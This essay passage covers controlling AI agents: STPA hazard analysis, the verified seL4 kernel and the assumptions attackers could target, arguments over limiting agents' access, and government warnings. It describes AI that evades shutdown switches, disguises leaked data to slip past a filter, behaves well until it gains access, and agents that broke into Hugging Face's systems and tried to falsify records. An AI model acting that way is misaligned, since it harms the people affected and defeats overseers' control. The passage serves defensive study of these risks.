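Suppose the agent starts leaking details. The manager might not suspend it, because the only feedback is a daily summary that the agent writes. Or the manager might suspend it too late, since at 20 emails a minute the agent could send 28,800 between summaries. The manager might also restore its access before anyone has fixed the cause. Suspending the agent when nothing is wrong would do harm too, by leaving customers without answers.

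The analysis suggests two improvements that the count didn't. The manager should get the summary from the mail server's log instead of from the agent, and the server should block any reply containing another customer's address. Neither requires knowing why the agent would leak the details, although the block could miss an address the agent had disguised.

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) use the method to study how people could lose control of AI. They take a simple case, in which people operate a system that contains an AI, and go through each part of the control structure to ask how the AI's characteristics could make that part fail. For example, the operators' rules might be inadequate because regulation has fallen behind the technology, or because the AI works much faster than the operators do.

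One entry in Barrett and colleagues' table concerns a shutdown switch. The AI has goals its designers didn't intend and obeys commands only when they don't interfere with those goals. Barrett and colleagues classify this as a failure in the operators' model of the system. The operators think the switch works, so they may allow things they would forbid if they knew it didn't.

An engineer can use the table to look for causes of a failed command, and a regulator can use it to see which failures a characteristic of AI might lead to.

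Barrett and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Simon Mylius applied STPA to an AI system and found that it could identify causes of hazards that less structured methods may overlook. But they didn't compare their own approach with other methods, and they say no method can guarantee finding every hazard. An analyst can forget a loss, but a list of losses is usually much shorter than a list of attacks, and it doesn't grow each time someone invents a new technique.

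The study also leaves out systems in which several AI agents interact, so its table would be of limited help with an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. Barrett and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach could apply to a superintelligent AI. They suggest it might at least show designers that a planned system would be uncontrollable and that they shouldn't build it.

### What the seL4 proof covers

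The limits on an agent are only as reliable as the software that enforces them. The operating system's kernel does much of this enforcement by deciding which programs can use which parts of the machine. An agent that exploited a flaw in the kernel might regain much of the access its owner had taken away.

seL4 is a kernel that is small enough to prove correct. It has roughly 10,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for Linux. A program running on it can use a piece of memory or a device only if it holds a *capability*, a token that names the object and the permitted operations and that the program can't forge. Designers can therefore apply least privilege to every program on the machine.

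In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research centre, completed a computer-checked proof that the kernel's code does only what its specification allows:

behaviours(code) ⊆ behaviours(specification)

This is formal verification, like the proofs about cryptographic protocols, but applied to a working program. The proof rules out whole classes of common flaws, such as writing past the end of an area of memory. Later proofs showed that, in a suitable configuration, a program can't read or change anything it has no authority to use. For some processors, researchers also extended the proof from the source code to the machine code that runs.

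These results hold for every program that could run on the kernel, including one written by an AI far more capable than any person. If the assumptions hold, running more copies or searching for longer won't turn up a flaw of the kind the proof excludes, because there isn't one. The main assumptions are:

- The processor and memory work as documented, and nobody has tampered with them.
- The small amount of code that the proof doesn't cover, such as the code that starts the machine, is correct.
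- Devices such as network cards can't write to memory without the kernel's permission.
- Whoever configures the system gives each program the right capabilities.

The proof about reading other programs' data also leaves out timing. It covers information one program might leave in storage for another, but not information a program could convey by changing how long operations take. Kocher's attack on RSA used this kind of leak.

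In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in widely used processors that could let a program read data it had no right to see. No proof about a kernel's code could have ruled them out, because they were in the hardware. An attacker who can't find a flaw in seL4's verified code has to look for a false assumption in its proof, so those assumptions are the remaining attack surface. This is much better than relying on millions of lines of unproved code, because specialists can examine the assumptions one by one. But a single assumption, such as that the processor works as documented, can cover billions of transistors.

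Practical tests can check some of these assumptions. In a US military research programme, professional hackers started with control of one part of an unmanned helicopter's mission computer, which ran seL4, and failed to break into the rest. One team's failure is much weaker evidence than a proof, but the team attacked a real machine, with whatever flaws its hardware had.

The labor required is another limitation. The original proof took about 20 person-years. At the same rate per line, a proof for a kernel with 30 million lines would take about 60,000 person-years. AI could do much of this work, and a computer can check a proof even if no one trusts its author. People would still have to check that the specification matches what they want.

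A kernel also can't check whether a permitted action is wise. It could keep the shop's agent out of the payroll files, but it couldn't detect that an email contained the wrong customer's address.

### Access is what makes an agent useful

The main objection to limiting an agent's access is that the agent can do less. After the owner's changes, the shop's agent can no longer check a courier's website or write a program to find patterns in complaints. Stix and colleagues accept this, and they expect commercial and military competition to widen AI's access as its abilities improve, even if people are careful at first.

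They argue that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI has, or could get, enough ability and access to cause a catastrophe if it malfunctions. The malfunction could be misalignment or an ordinary fault. They compare this state to sitting on a powder keg, and think most paths from it eventually lead to people losing control.

The word "eventually" makes this argument hard to assess. If the annual chance of catastrophe stayed at 1%, the total chance would reach 63% over a century. If the annual chance started at 1% but halved every decade, the total chance would never exceed about 18%. So the conclusion depends on whether safeguards improve faster than AI's abilities and access grow, and Stix and colleagues give no estimate of this. They think people could hold off a catastrophe with several layers of safeguards. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook*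 (2025), a summary of the report, advises avoiding or delaying the state of vulnerability where possible, which may mean giving up some uses of AI.

One reply to the objection is that much of the access people grant isn't useful. The company in ASD's purchasing example gave its agent broad access for convenience, and the shop's agent never needed 40 mailboxes. Removing such access sacrifices little besides the time spent setting up the limits.

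Owners can also start with narrow access and widen it as they learn how an agent behaves, as ASD recommends. This works well for agents that make mistakes, because the mistakes show up while the stakes are low. It is less reassuring for a misaligned agent that behaves well until it has enough access to achieve its goal. ASD also suggests considering alternatives, such as dropping a low-value process instead of automating it.

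These replies don't remove the pressure where wide access is profitable. Suppose it earns a company an extra £200,000 a year but adds a 2% annual chance of an incident that would cost the company £5 million. The expected cost is £100,000, so the company gains by taking the risk. If the same incident would cost other people another £10 million, the expected cost to everyone is £300,000, which is more than the £200,000 gained. The gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list and Hugging Face were both in the position of these other people. Making companies pay for such harm would give them a reason to keep access narrow.

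An army that fears its opponent will act faster has a reason to remove human checks on its AI. Legal liability is harder to use against this pressure, because no court can make a rival state pay for taking risks with its AI. Agreements between states could reduce the pressure, but each side would need a way to verify what access the other had given its systems.

### Low-risk tasks and warning levels

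ASD and its partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Until standards mature, they say, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and should prioritise containing risk and being able to reverse an agent's actions over efficiency. Taken literally, this advice would rule out even the shop's narrowed agent, because it handles addresses and money.

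The advice is also hard to reconcile with what some of the same governments do. The US National Security Agency helped write it, but the US military has put AI models on classified networks. This supports Stix and colleagues' prediction that strategic pressure will override caution.

ASD (2026) issued another warning about the risks of increasingly capable agents on 24 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The alert, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, advises organisations on reducing those risks. After the gym incident, ASD told individuals as well as organisations to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to review and approve what they do. It advised businesses with online services to scan their software for flaws, since agents might find and exploit them quickly.

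*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, concentrates on recognising danger early. It uses a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for threats such as an impending attack, and lists seven warning signs, including deception, attempts to avoid shutdown, and acquiring resources without authorisation. Least privilege makes this last sign easier to spot. If the shop has recorded that its agent may read one mailbox, an attempt to open a second is plainly a warning. An agent with permission to read all 40 could open any of them without attracting attention.

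The institute also proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. At level 4, they include widespread incidents in ordinary use, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, people can no longer correct the systems, and there is large-scale harm.

The attack on Hugging Face does not fit this scale well. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but the agents broke into another company's systems and tried to falsify records, actions closer to the signs of level 4. A test is controlled only if its limits hold, so a better scale would rate an incident by what the AI reached.
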